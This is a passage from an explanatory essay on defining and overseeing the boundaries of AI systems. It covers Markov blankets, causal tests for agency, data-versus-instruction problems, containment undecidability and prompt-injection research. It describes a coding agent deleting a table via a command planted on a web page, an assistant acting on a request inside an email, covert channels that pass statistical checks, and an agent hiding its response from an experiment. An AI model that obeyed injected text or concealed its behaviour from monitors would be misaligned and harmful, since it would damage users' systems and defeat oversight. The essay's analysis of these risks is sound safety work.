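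Supporters of the theory accept that there are many blankets. Bruineberg and colleagues quote the philosopher Andy Clark, who co-wrote the argument about Otto's notebook and holds that such boundaries are often "both malleable (over time) and multiple (at a given time)". *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (Sandved-Smith and Da Costa, 2024) places one blanketed system inside another to model a mind that has beliefs about its own beliefs. Nested blankets are useful in a theory of minds, but an overseer who wants one boundary for monitoring, sandboxing and attribution still has to choose among them.

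Some critics have made the opposite complaint, that interesting systems such as candle flames have no blanket because their edges are unstable and their material is constantly replaced. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) replies with a mathematical result that the probability of finding a blanket between parts of a system approaches 1 as the system gains variables. The result depends on weakening the definition to "soft" blankets, which don't seal the inside off completely. This answers the complaint about candle flames, but if nearly every large system has a blanket in this sense, then having one is very weak evidence that something is an agent, or even a single thing.

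### Blankets that move

A method that finds a Markov blanket at one moment must also identify which blanket belongs to the same thing a moment later. Biehl's *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2018) illustrates this problem with gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid of a simple simulated universe called the Game of Life. Methods that pick out structures one time-step at a time work well while a glider travels alone. But when two gliders collide and one comes out, these methods cannot tell whether it is either of the originals. Biehl finds the same gap in Friston's 2013 account.

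Commenters on the summary of Critch's work raise a related problem with agents that move. When a grasshopper jumps, the regions of space that contain the insect and its surface change, so a Markov blanket made of fixed regions must either change drastically with every jump or become enormous. Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, once argued that agents' boundaries are not Markov blankets, but has since withdrawn the argument. One commenter replies that statistical independence defines a blanket, so it need not stay in a fixed place, but admits to having no full account of how to track a moving one.

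Researchers have proposed at least two technical ways to find a boundary by measurement. Biehl proposes to evaluate whole patterns across space and time, and to count a pattern as one entity if every part of it makes the other parts more probable. He says this is infeasible for large systems without considerable approximation. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) presents an algorithm that labels each small element of a system as inside, boundary or outside. The labels can change over time, which suits a flame, whose material comes and goes. An element must be part of the boundary before it can move from inside to outside.

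The algorithm might also suit a software agent, since a run can move from one container to another, and a file can begin as the agent's private notes and end up in a repository that several teams use. But finding blankets is NP-hard even in a system that doesn't change, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The algorithm therefore looks for a simpler, large-scale description of the system, so its blankets are approximate. Engineers have an easier option, since they can give each run an identifier and record every transfer instead of trying to discover the boundary.

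### A correlation is not a wire

Friston's theory relies on two conditions that are easily confused. The first is that the inside and the outside influence each other only through the blanket. The second is the statistical condition in the equation above. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, prove that neither condition implies the other by constructing systems that satisfy one and violate the other.

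Suppose an agent learns at noon that a server is down and writes this in its notes. At one o'clock it receives a message about something else. The server is probably still down, so the notes and the server's state are correlated even given the one o'clock message. The equation fails at that moment, although nothing has bypassed the agent's inputs. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa state the condition for entire histories, which would include the noon report. An overseer would likewise need the complete log of what crossed the boundary, not just the latest entry.

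The equation can also hold when an outsider has influenced the agent directly. Suppose the outsider sends the agent a hidden yes or no, first tossing a fair coin in secret and reversing the answer if it lands heads. An investigator who records the scrambled answer but not the toss finds no correlation between the scrambled answer and the original. If the agent also has the result of the toss, it can unscramble the message. The investigator would detect the channel only by examining the toss and the scrambled answer together. Passing the statistical test is therefore weak evidence that a system has no covert channel, especially if someone has tried to hide one.

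Friston and colleagues concede that neither condition implies the other in general. They reply that the free energy principle applies only to systems that satisfy both, and that early versions failed to make this explicit. This defends the theory by narrowing its scope, and it means an investigator has to establish the pattern of influence from something other than the correlations. Engineers can partly do this for software by reading the code and the network rules. Biehl and colleagues also object to the claim that the inside of such a system can be interpreted as making inferences about the outside, but a boundary could exist whether or not that claim is true.

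### The doctor's hammer

Bruineberg and colleagues make a more philosophical objection. They distinguish *Pearl blankets*, which are features of a statistical model, from *Friston blankets*, which are supposed to be real edges in the world. A Pearl blanket is like a contour line on a map, which helps a walker but isn't a physical line on the hillside. They argue that the literature on the free energy principle often infers Friston blankets from Pearl blankets without justifying the step.

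Their example is the knee-jerk reflex. When a doctor taps the tendon below a patient's knee with a hammer, nerve cells in the spine fire and the leg kicks. The patient could also fire the same nerve cells by deciding to move the leg. If the patient's own command is the inside, the firing is its effect and the hammer is another cause of that effect. The rule for blankets therefore includes the hammer in the patient's blanket, though a sensible account of where a patient ends would leave out the doctor's equipment.

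A shared file produces the same result in software. If a coding agent and another team's program can both write to a configuration file, the other program's action is part of the blanket of the agent's decision. Including it is statistically correct, because learning that the other program wrote a dangerous line makes it less likely that the agent did, and an investigator would want that information. But a company that used the blanket to decide which programs belonged inside its agent's boundary would include the other team's program.

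The blanket also depends on how finely someone models the system. The hammer stretches a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the spine. A model that includes those steps puts the signal in the blanket and leaves the hammer outside, and a still finer model puts something else in the blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that a Friston blanket can't simply be detected and then used to settle where a system ends.

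Defenders have answered in different ways. *The empire strikes back* (2021) treats the supposed two kinds of blanket as one construct in two mathematical settings, one for static inference and one for systems that change randomly over time. It argues that the theory also works when understood as a modelling tool. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept the distinction but see a continuum between a useful tool and a real boundary. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) argues that applying the principle doesn't necessarily mean mistaking a model for the system it describes, though it grants that the mistake is possible.

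None of these replies removes the dependence on the model. If blankets are modelling tools, the modeller's choice of variables determines where they fall. If some blankets correspond to real boundaries, an investigator needs another way to tell which ones do. Markov blankets are more useful to an overseer for checking a proposed boundary than for finding one. The overseer names the inside, the outside and the permitted channels, then looks for correlations between inside and outside that the channels don't explain.

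### Systems that would act differently

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) take a different approach, based on experiments. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to make a profit is an agent because it would set another price if it knew its customers would react differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

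The method uses a *causal graph*, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can choose to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. In the ordinary graph, one arrow runs from the mouse's choice to its position, and another runs from its position to whether it gets the cheese.

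A *mechanised* causal graph adds a second variable, called a mechanism, for each of these three. The mechanism sets how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. For the position, it is the slipperiness of the ice; for getting the cheese, it is the probability that the cheese is on the right; and for the choice, it is the mouse's policy. An experimenter can then change a mechanism, let the mouse learn about the change over repeated trials, and see whether its policy changes.

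If the mouse moves as chosen with probability p and the cheese is on the right with probability q, then choosing to go right succeeds with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The first term is the chance that the mouse goes right and the cheese is there, and the second is the chance that the mouse slips to the left and the cheese is on the left.

| Moves as chosen (p) | Cheese on the right (q) | Success going right | Success going left | Better choice |
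|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 + 0.075 = 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 + 0.675 = 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

Changing either q from 0.9 to 0.1 or p from 0.75 to 0.25 reverses the better choice, so a mouse that adapts will switch. The experimenter therefore draws two arrows to the mouse's policy, one from the mechanism for the cheese and one from the mechanism for the ice. These arrows run opposite to the causal order within a trial, where the choice affects whether the mouse gets the cheese, because the mouse chooses based on the consequences it expects.

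A further experiment distinguishes the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. If the experimenter makes the cheese equally available wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. The mouse still responds to changes in where the cheese is likely to be, because getting the cheese has no further effect in the graph that the experimenter could cut off. The algorithm therefore labels the mouse's choice a decision and the cheese a goal.

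Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct graph under strong assumptions. The experimenter must be able to set every mechanism, and the agents must learn of each change and respond optimally. An agent that noticed the experiment and chose to hide its response would violate the last assumption. The procedure also assigns all the decisions of a person and a robot to a single agent if the two share exactly the same goal, which Kenton and colleagues regard as an error to fix in later work. Attribution often requires telling such agents apart, since a developer and a coding agent may well have the same goal.

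### The variables come first

The algorithm starts from a list of variables that somebody has to supply. Kenton and colleagues use the example of a thermometer to show how much depends on this list. A designer draws a blueprint, a factory builds the thermometer, and the thermometer gives a correct or incorrect reading.

| Variables in the model | What the algorithm labels a decision | What it labels a goal |
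|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | Blueprint | Correct reading |
| Thermometer, correct reading | Thermometer | Correct reading |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

All three descriptions are reasonable. The thermometer is unchanged, but it is an intermediate step in the first, a decision in the second and a goal in the third. Kenton and colleagues say that the choice of variables is a frame, and Abel and colleagues drew on this result for their wider claim about agency.

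Even the number of agents can depend on how detailed the graph is. Some learning programs have two parts: a *critic* that predicts how much reward each action will bring and an *actor* that uses those predictions to choose actions. A detailed graph of such a program contains two agents, since the critic aims to predict accurately and the actor aims to score well by the critic's predictions. A coarser graph of the same program contains one agent that seeks reward. Kenton and colleagues call both graphs accurate. An AI product in which one model plans and another checks the plan would probably raise the same issue, and the experiment wouldn't determine whether the product's owner should log one system or two.

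Still, once the modeller has chosen the variables and how to change them, the arrows in the result depend on what the system does, not only on the modeller's assumptions. Two investigators who make the same choices should find the same arrows, and either could turn out to be wrong about which part is the agent.

### A frozen policy that can still read

A second consequence of the definition is that a finished system may not be an agent, even if the system together with the process that created it is. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat carries on as before and makes the room colder and colder, so by this definition it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most programs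 trained by reinforcement learning. Training would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy is frozen and generally won't adapt.

A language model's weights are also usually frozen once the model is in use. By this reasoning, the model fails the test but the company's training process passes, so an investigator looking for the agent would have to include the training process. That would add a fifth line, extending back in time, to the four around the deleted table.

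*In-context learning* complicates this. A language model can pick up a new pattern from the text in its context without any change to its weights. If a prompt gives the mouse's two probabilities, a current model can work out the better direction, and it will answer differently when the numbers change. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because people adjust when told that the consequences of their actions have changed, and a language model can be told this too.

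Whether the model has changed its policy depends on what "policy" means. If it means the complete rule that maps any context to an output, the policy has not changed, because the news about the cheese is just another input. If it means how the system acts in this task after learning how the task works, the policy has changed. The mechanised graph supports the second reading. Kenton and colleagues let the mouse learn from earlier trials before they measure its policy, and a record of earlier trials in the context does the same for a language model. The weights alone would still fail the test, but a run could pass because the harness keeps adding results to the context.

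The mouse example also suggests a test. An experimenter could give a language model records of trials under each of the four combinations of p and q, without stating the probabilities. A model that heads for the side where the cheese usually is would do well in the first two rows of the table and badly in the last two, where the ice reverses most moves. A model that responds to the consequences of its choices would get all four right. As a control, the experimenter could make the cheese equally available on both sides and see whether changes to the ice still altered the model's choice. Success would show that the run as a whole adapts, but not how to divide the adaptation among the weights, the context and the harness. Stored notes could also carry the adaptation from one run to the next.

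The same kind of experiment could help show whether the coding agent was aiming to delete the table. Engineers could rerun the agent many times, telling it in half the runs that the build job executes the configuration file on a live database, and in the other half that nothing executes the file. If the agent includes the command equally often in both, the deletion was a side effect. If it includes the command mainly when it expects the job to run the file, it is steering towards the deletion. If it leaves the command out when it expects the file to run, it avoids the deletion when it knows about it, which suggests that it didn't know on the original afternoon. How much the agent contributed to causing the loss is a separate question.

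## What changes when a program can treat data as instructions?

In the case of the deleted table, the coding agent saved the configuration file as text, and ten hours later the build job ran the same unedited file as a list of commands. Almost every computer can use the same bytes as data or as instructions, and the idea predates the first such machines.

### One memory for instructions and data

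In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time. A fixed table of rules gives, for each combination of symbol and internal state, the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. Turing showed that one *universal machine*, with a single fixed table, can do any calculation that another such machine can. Its tape holds the other machine's table, written as a string of symbols, followed by that machine's input. The universal machine looks up each rule in the string and carries it out.

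The table is one machine's program and part of the other machine's input. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) points out that the exchange also works in reverse, because one can build a machine from the description on the tape. *Programs as Diagrams* (2022) shows how to encode any item of data as a program that returns it. *An Algorithmic Approach to Information and Meaning* (2011) concludes that the distinction between data and programs is a convention rather than fundamental.

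Operators of some machines before the EDVAC, an early electronic computer, changed a program by moving cables on a plugboard. John von Neumann's 1945 report on the EDVAC turned the idea of keeping instructions and data in one memory into a practical design. In his design, the first binary digit of each word showed whether it was a number or an instruction, but later stored-program machines generally dropped this mark. With stored programs, one program can load, write or repair another. A compiler, for example, reads a programmer's text and produces machine instructions, which are only output until somebody runs them.

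The Harvard Mark I, a relay computer of the 1940s, read its instructions from punched tape and held its data in electromechanical counters, so no calculation could alter the instructions. Some small controllers still keep instructions and data in separate memories, although most modern chips described as Harvard machines let programs read the instruction memory as data.

Operating systems have since brought back part of the separation by requiring that a block of memory never be writable and executable at once. This guards against an old attack in which an outsider hides machine instructions in an oversized input and gets the program to jump to them. The processor will not execute the block that holds the input. Web browsers have to work around the rule because they translate the scripts on web pages into machine instructions as they go. They fill a block while it is writable and then switch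 it to executable.

### A five-line interpreter

An interpreter is a program that reads commands and carries them out. This one, in the language Python, prepares a database:

```
for line in open("setup.txt"):
    command, table = line.split()
    if command == "create": create_table(table)
    if command == "copy": copy_table(table)
    if command == "delete": delete_table(table)
```

Suppose an interpreter runs on a machine that perfectly separates instructions from data. The interpreter's instructions sit in memory that nothing can alter, and `setup.txt` sits in memory that the processor never executes. The interpreter still creates an empty table for testing if the file contains `create test_orders`, and deletes the company's customer records if it contains `delete customers`. In both cases, the processor takes its instructions only from the interpreter and treats the file as data, as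 the hardware requires. Yet whoever can write to the file determines what happens to the database.

The separation still limits what a file can do, since no file can make these five lines send an email. The interpreter's author sets the range of possible actions, and the file's author chooses among them. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) similarly describes configuration file formats as having a grammar that a machine can check but acting only "through the code that reads" them. Checking the grammar catches a misspelt command but not `delete customers`, which is grammatically valid.

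"Program" and "data" therefore describe how software uses a file, and the right term can depend on which software is reading it. A backup program copies the sixteen or so characters in `setup.txt`, while the interpreter follows them as instructions. The distinction is also a matter of degree. A number that limits the size of a test table affects what the software does too, though few engineers would call it a command.

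This makes the membership test hard to apply, because the test requires a settled answer about what is inside a boundary. A company might define its AI system as the programs it runs, excluding the data they read. But the configuration file is data to the agent's file editor and a program to the build job, so this definition both excludes and includes it. The model's weights are a file of numbers that ordinary software multiplies together, so they are data to the processor, yet a definition that excluded them would be absurd. The context is data in the same sense, although a model may follow commands it finds there, which is what a prompt injection exploits.

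Engineers can repair the definition by listing each file with its reader, as in "this file, as read by this build job". The repaired list passes the membership test when first written, but it is less likely to pass the stability test, because another team can later add a reader without touching the file or telling the people who keep the list.

### Where one program ends

In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) studied how self-copying might begin, without anyone designing it, among programs that don't separate instructions from data. Their main language, BFF, has ten instructions, which move two pointers along a tape, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and repeat a stretch of code. The program is itself the tape, so a program that writes anything overwrites either itself or its neighbour.

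The experiment starts with 131,072 programs, each of 64 random bytes. In every round, or epoch, the software pairs programs at random, joins each pair into a 128-byte tape and runs the tape from the beginning. The run ends when the code fails or after it has read 8,192 characters. The software then cuts the tape in the middle and returns both halves to the pool. The software does not score or reward programs. A background process changes bytes at random, at a rate of 0.024 per cent.

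In experiments by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, self-copying programs took over the pool within 16,000 epochs in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. One such program copies a byte each time round a loop, moving the reading pointer right and the writing pointer left. The copy comes out backwards, but it still works because the program is a palindrome. A self-copier present by chance at the start rarely explains the takeovers, since only 3 of 1,000 runs had a takeover within 128 epochs, compared with 22 per cent when the experimenters planted a working self-copier.

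Agüera y Arcas and colleagues credited interaction and self-modification for most of these self-copiers, but a follow-up by some of the same researchers has weakened that explanation. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that runs a program against random neighbours for five generations and checks how many of its 64 bytes survive in place. In the paired pool, the first self-copier appeared after about 5 million tested programs on average. Drawing programs at random took 29 million tests, but this fell to 94,000 when the draw favoured working instructions and one useful number. Pairing lets self-copiers spread, because a program has to meet another to overwrite it, but it isn't an especially good way to find them.

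While a joined pair is running, it is hard to say where the first program ends. The cut after byte 64 exists only in the software that joins and splits the tapes, and no BFF instruction refers to it. A loop can open in the first half and close in the second. The end of the first program is also unclear if it is a self-copier that has so far written half of itself into its neighbour.

| Rule for membership | What belongs to the first program |
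|---|---|
| Position | The 64 bytes in the first half |
| Origin | 96 bytes: the original 64 and the 32 copies in the second half |
| Execution | The few bytes of the copying loop, wherever they are |

All three rules have their uses. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used the second rule when they tagged every byte with the time and place it entered the pool. Copying a byte also copied its tag, so they could trace the first self-copier in one run to a particular tape and epoch. With such tags, an investigator could say where each byte came from without deciding which program it belonged to.

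Another version of the experiment uses a single tape of 65,536 bytes that is never cut. A self-copier is then a stretch of the tape, and checking every stretch to find one generally takes too much computation. One self-copier that arose on such a tape, in a different language, copied the beginning of the next self-copier on the tape instead of its own beginning. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, no self-copier appeared in billions of executions, and the shortest one the researchers could write by hand took 60 bytes.

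Coding agents don't normally run joined to their neighbours in this way, and an operating system stops most programs from writing into each other's memory. The cut at byte 64 is more like the edge of a shared folder. It makes clear who owns what before and after each run, but it doesn't restrain the code during the run.

### No checker is right about every program

An overseer who can't classify a file by looking at it might still try to predict what will happen when it runs. The classic limit on such predictions is the *halting problem*, the task of determining whether any given program will ever stop on a given input. Turing proved that no program can always answer correctly. Suppose a checker program could. Then someone could write a program that runs the checker on that program's own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, looping forever if the answer is "stops" and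 stopping if the answer is "runs forever", so either answer would be wrong. The proof relies on programs being able to take programs, including themselves, as data.

In the 1980s the computer scientist Fred Cohen used the same contradiction to show that perfect virus detection is impossible. He defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by altering them to include a copy of itself, possibly a modified one. For any supposedly perfect detector, a programmer can write a program that runs the detector on its own code, infects other files if the verdict is "not a virus", and does nothing if the verdict is "virus", so either verdict is wrong. Antivirus companies can still sell detectors because customers will pay for one that catches most viruses.

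*Rice's theorem*, from 1953, covers almost every question of this kind. It applies to any *semantic* property, meaning one that depends on what a program does and not on how its code looks, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. No algorithm can decide such a property for all programs. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of whether an agent ever acts outside its permitted set. Whether the agent's code is shorter than 100 lines is not a semantic property, and an algorithm can decide it by counting the lines.

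The proof turns a question about behaviour into one about halting. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) gives a short version in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. Suppose that a program that never produces a result lacks the property, and choose a program that has it. A combined program can run any other program first and start the chosen one only if that program stops. The combined program then has the property exactly when the other program stops, so a perfect test for the property would solve the halting problem. If a program that never produces a result has the property, the same argument works with a chosen program that lacks it.

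### The case that containment is impossible

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to a *superintelligence*, a hypothetical machine far more capable than any human.

1. The machine runs a program R on an input D, which describes the state of the world, and acts on the result.
2. Containing the machine means blocking R whenever running it on D would harm people, and allowing it otherwise. This requires a test, Harm(R, D), that always gives the right answer in finite time.
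3. Take any program T and any input I. Build a program called HaltHarm that first runs T on I in isolation and then performs an operation known to harm people.
4. HaltHarm does harm exactly when T stops on I, because otherwise it never reaches the harmful operation.
5. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I. Since nothing can, Harm doesn't exist.

The five steps would apply equally to a pocket calculator that could run any program. To apply them to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate every program, may encounter every input, and can perform at least one harmful operation. It might therefore run HaltHarm. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve the containment problem in every case, and that in practice some error will always remain, however small. Co-author Iyad Rahwan goes further in the Max Planck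 Society's press release *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, describing the containment algorithm as unusable.

The proof is sound, but it depends on the second step's definition of containment, which requires allowing everything harmless as well as blocking everything harmful. A guard who refuses every request harms nobody but fails this definition. The theorem also only rules out a method that works for every program and input. For a single program and input, either "harmful" or "harmless" is correct, and the theorem doesn't rule out an engineer finding out which.

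*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), makes this second point with an analogy. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras's theorem still has a proof. Engineers have likewise proved that particular operating systems are correct. CSER also rejects the assumption about superintelligence, because a designer could build a very capable AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines. It grants that the consequences of running such an AI may be hard to predict for more ordinary reasons, such as its complexity.

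Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this. They argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence would be written in a general-purpose language and take the state of the world as its input. The point about language is weak, because nearly all verified software is written in general-purpose languages. Their point about input is stronger. If a machine runs any program it receives, predicting whether it will halt on every input means answering the halting question for all programs, even though the machine itself is fixed and well understood.

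Coding agents fit that description fairly closely, since their job is to write and run programs. CSER expects a capable system to choose routines that help solve its problem, and such routines usually stop. That expectation is reasonable when the system chooses the routine. But in the case of the deleted table, the command came from a web page, and an attacker could have picked it because it was hard to check.

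### What a cautious gatekeeper can do

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) studies a more modest overseer than the one in Alfonseca and colleagues' proof. An AI assistant submits programs, and a gatekeeper reads each one and decides whether to run it. A program must never perform one forbidden operation, which Pérez-Acle calls opening the safe. The gatekeeper has no time limit, but it needs evidence a machine can check in finite time.

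If a program opens the safe at step 5,000, running it for 5,000 steps proves that it violates this rule, but no such record can prove that a program will never open the safe. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two prime numbers. The program never opens the safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. It passed a test of a million steps and every shorter test. For a rule about secrecy, finite evidence can't always prove a violation or compliance, because two published reports that agree so far may differ later, and a report that seems to have stopped may only be slow.

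Rules that never approve an unsafe program must therefore reject some safe ones. Pérez-Acle shows how to construct, for any set of sound rules, a safe program that they reject. The program searches for a certificate that the rules would accept as proof of its own safety, and does something unsafe if it finds one. Because the rules are sound, no such certificate exists, so the program never does anything unsafe. The rules therefore fail to approve a safe program that is only slightly longer than the rules themselves.

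Refusing some harmless programs is a real drawback, but often a tolerable one. The gatekeeper needs a checkable list that includes every program it must run and no forbidden program, and it may refuse anything else. The Linux kernel works this way with small extension programs in a format called eBPF, admitting only those that a verifier can prove safe. In *proof-carrying code*, the program's author supplies the proof and the gatekeeper only checks it. A developer whose harmless program fails such a check has to rewrite it, which is annoying but rarely disastrous.

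A time limit makes it possible to predict whether a program will open the safe, but the prediction can take a lot of computation. Anyone can find out whether a program opens the safe within T steps by running it for T steps in isolation. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right can't do much better in the worst case. In one simulation, eight checkers each faced a program written to run that checker on the program's own code and do the opposite of what it predicted. The checker that simulated the whole time limit was right at all eight limits tested, and the seven faster ones were wrong every time. The finite memory of real computers doesn't help much either, since a machine with only 100 bits of memory has more than 10³⁰ possible states.

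Ordinary programs are much easier to check. Pérez-Acle drew 2.2 million programs at random, of which about 1.6 per cent were unsafe. A test of 8 steps passed 30 per cent of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, the longest in the sample, but a test of 128 steps caught every unsafe program, whatever its length. These results are encouraging about programs that are unsafe by accident, but they are a poor guide to programs from a capable agent or attacker with a reason to get past the gatekeeper, because those are not chosen at random.

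### Permitting only what can be checked

The remaining reply is to design the system so that the hard questions don't arise. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, an earlier version of their paper, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose building AI systems from parts with proven properties and making sure they always stop. A neural network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so it always produces an output. If the input has L bits, a tester could in principle try all 2ᴸ inputs. More practically, a judge program can inspect each output and replace any it rejects with a harmless one. Melo and colleagues regard writing the judge as the main difficulty.

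The guarantee covers the model and can fail once a harness calls the model in a loop. Each call stops, but the loop may not, and a judge that approves outputs one at a time has not approved their combined effect. Melo and colleagues restore the guarantee of stopping with a counter that ends the work after a fixed number of steps. A certificate for the model therefore does not cover the run, because a few lines of ordinary software can determine whether the run stops.

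The five-line interpreter is an even simpler case. Its language has no loops or conditions, so an auditor can read a file and list every table it will delete. If the build job instead passes each line to a general command shell, Rice's theorem applies and no auditor can guarantee a correct verdict on every file. The company makes this choice when it picks a configuration language, before an agent writes anything in it.

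Gumbau Mezquita objects that a check covers only the system someone examined, and that an advanced AI may modify itself. By Rice's theorem, applied this time to the process of modification, no algorithm can determine for every system and every modification whether the system will remain safe. The remedies all have drawbacks. A designer can restrict the permitted changes, which limits how far the system can improve, or stop the system after each change until a new check is complete, which takes time. Gumbau Mezquita treats these drawbacks as a deep conflict between safety and generality. For an agent with a business task, they look more like the burden of a review before each software update, which companies already accept.

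Such a review has to cover more than the agent's own code, since an agent can also modify itself by editing its stored instructions. If a colleague changes the build job so that it executes lines it used to ignore, the agent's old files will have different effects even though nobody has edited them. To catch this, the auditor would have to notice the change to the build job.

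## Can a language model keep instructions apart from the text it reads?

In the deleted-table case, the build job ran the configuration file as commands because somebody had written a program to do that, and anyone can read the program to find out which files it will run. A language model has no comparable rule. It learned from examples when to act on a sentence and when to translate, summarise or quote it, and it may act on a sentence in one document but only summarise the same sentence in another.

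### One sequence of tokens

Before each call to the model, the harness joins the whole context into a single text, including any standing instructions from the operator (the company that deploys the model). A program then splits this text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and the model replaces each token with a list of numbers called its *embedding*. All embeddings come from one table, so "delete" gets the same numbers whether it came from the user or a web page. The same layers of calculation then process every token, combining it with information from the tokens before it.

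The harness marks the source of each passage with *role labels*, special tokens that open and close the sections for the operator, the user, the model's own replies and the tool results. Developers train models to give the operator's instructions priority over the user's, and to treat tool results as information only. This training makes a model likely to respect the labels, but nothing forces it to, because the labels are just more input to its calculation. An operating system, by contrast, blocks any write that a file permission forbids.

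A harness can keep a fake label in a web page from working as a real one by encoding it as ordinary characters. It is much harder to keep the page's text from sounding like a user. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained a simple classifier to read a role from a model's internal state. The training passages were identical except for their labels, so the classifier could learn only how the labels affect that state. When Ye and colleagues removed or replaced the labels in a real conversation, the classifier still sorted the passages mostly by their style. The model apparently represents text labelled as a user's request in much the same way as text that merely sounds like one.

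Training a model to resist attacks doesn't necessarily teach it to use the labels that mark who wrote each part of its input. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, gave models operator instructions to refuse certain requests, then added a sentence lifting that restriction. The sentence should take effect only if it comes from the operator. A GPT-3.5 model refused 74 per cent of requests when the sentence was in the operator's section and 100 per cent when it was in the user's. After security training, it refused 99.2 and 99.8 per cent respectively. The training had taught the model to reject a suspicious sentence regardless of who wrote it.

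Wang and colleagues then trained another model on harmless examples and found that it relied on two shortcuts. It treated certain kinds of task as instructions wherever they appeared, so swapping the contents of the operator's and user's sections left its answers largely unchanged. It also gave priority to whatever came first. In one test, adding a general remark before the operator's main instruction cut the model's success rate from 100 per cent to below 50 per cent. Extra training examples reduced its reliance on both shortcuts, but Wang and colleagues expect new ones to appear. They got better results by renumbering the tokens' positions to leave a large gap between the two sections.

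### Prompt injection

A *prompt injection* is text that someone without authority to instruct a model places in material the model reads, and that the model then follows as an instruction. In the direct form, a user tries to override the operator's instructions. In the indirect form, an outsider puts the text in a web page, email or file that the model will read while working for someone else. The deleted-table case was an indirect prompt injection if the web page's author planted the command on purpose.

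The same failure can happen without an attacker. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, give the example of an email assistant that had orders to summarise messages and never to act on requests inside them. The sender of a friendly note about a team event asked the recipient to send back a confirmation. The model sent the confirmation itself, treating an ordinary request to a colleague as an order from its user.

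### A measure of separation

Zverev and colleagues wanted to measure how well a model keeps the two kinds of text apart. They describe a model as a function g with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data, and define its separation score as

sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

Here s is a task, d is the data for that task, and x is an extra instruction unrelated to either. D measures how much two sets of possible outputs differ, and E is the average over many examples. The score compares the model's behavior when x is in the data with its behavior when x is in the instructions. A model that just joined its two inputs together would behave identically in both cases and score zero.

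Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because a model has far too many possible outputs. Zverev and colleagues therefore chose extra instructions that have a one-word answer, and they call that answer the witness. In one example, the task is to say whether a comment about a product launch is positive or negative, and the extra instruction asks what a group of crows is called. If the question is placed in the comment and "murder" appears in the output, the model answered the question instead of treating it as part of the comment. The practical score counts only the cases in which the witness appears when the question is among the instructions. It is the share of those cases in which the witness does not appear when the question is among the data. For example, if a model answers 80 questions placed among the instructions, and still answers 20 of those when they are among the data, it scores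 60/80, or 75 per cent.

The first scores, for nine models from 2023 and 2024, ranged from 13.3 to 73.2 per cent. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, possibly because a small model struggles to do two tasks at once and drops the second. A carefully chosen prompt raised GPT-4's score from 20.8 to 95.3 per cent, although GPT-4 had helped to write the test examples and still answered hundreds of questions it should have ignored. Further training raised the average for the seven open models from 37.5 to 95.5 per cent. But it made them less useful, since they carried out 50.0 per cent of the extra instructions they were supposed to follow, down from 67.8 per cent.

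These early scores probably understate the models' ability a little. None of the models had a separate input for data, so Zverev and colleagues put the data in the user's message, and developers train chat models to do what users ask.

### Turning the data by 90 degrees

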